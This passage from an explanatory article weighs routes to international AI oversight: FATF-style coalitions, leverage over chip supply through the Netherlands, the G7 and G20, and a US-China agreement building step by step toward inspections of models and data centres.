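A few leading governments could also start without everyone else. The IPS Journal essay cites two bodies that governments set up quickly this way, the International Energy Agency and the Financial Action Task Force. The energy agency followed the 1973 oil shock. The task force, which sets rules against money laundering, began in 1989 with 16 members and now has about 40. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but countries that ignore them can end up on a public list that makes banks wary of doing business there.

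An AI group could use access to chips in the same way if the right countries joined. The 20 countries whose leaders signed the September call include the Netherlands, where ASML makes its chip-printing machines. They do not include the United States or China, and Taiwan, where most of the chips are made, is not a member of the UN. Without these three, the group could develop tests and train inspectors, but it would have no right to visit most of the important data centres.

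Støre wants the G7 and the G20 to take a larger part because they are more focused than the UN. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Britain's presidency in 2027 will give supporters a chance to raise the idea there. But the G20 also includes enough other governments to make agreement on inspection difficult. According to the IPS Journal essay, bank regulators can work together internationally because they have similar jobs at home, whereas few countries have an AI ministry, and none of those ministries can investigate or punish companies.

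### Starting with Washington and Beijing

The remaining possibility is for the United States and China to reach an agreement and then invite others to join, which is roughly how the NPT came about. This would cover most of the leading developers from the start and avoid the UN agency that Trump has rejected.

The United States could later transfer its inspections to the IAEA because its bilateral agreements of the 1950s already gave it some right to visit the reactors. The dialogue with China has created no such rights, so the agreements are a less encouraging precedent than they may seem. If the dialogue continues as planned, each side will tell the other about serious incidents and describe how it tests models, but neither will be able to check what the other says.

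It could still lead to inspection. The two governments might begin by each running the same test on one of its own models and comparing the results, which would reveal little about how either model works. They could then let each other's experts watch a test, and later count the chips at one site in each country. None of these steps requires a new agency, but each would give a future agency a tested procedure and a right that the two leading powers had already granted each other.
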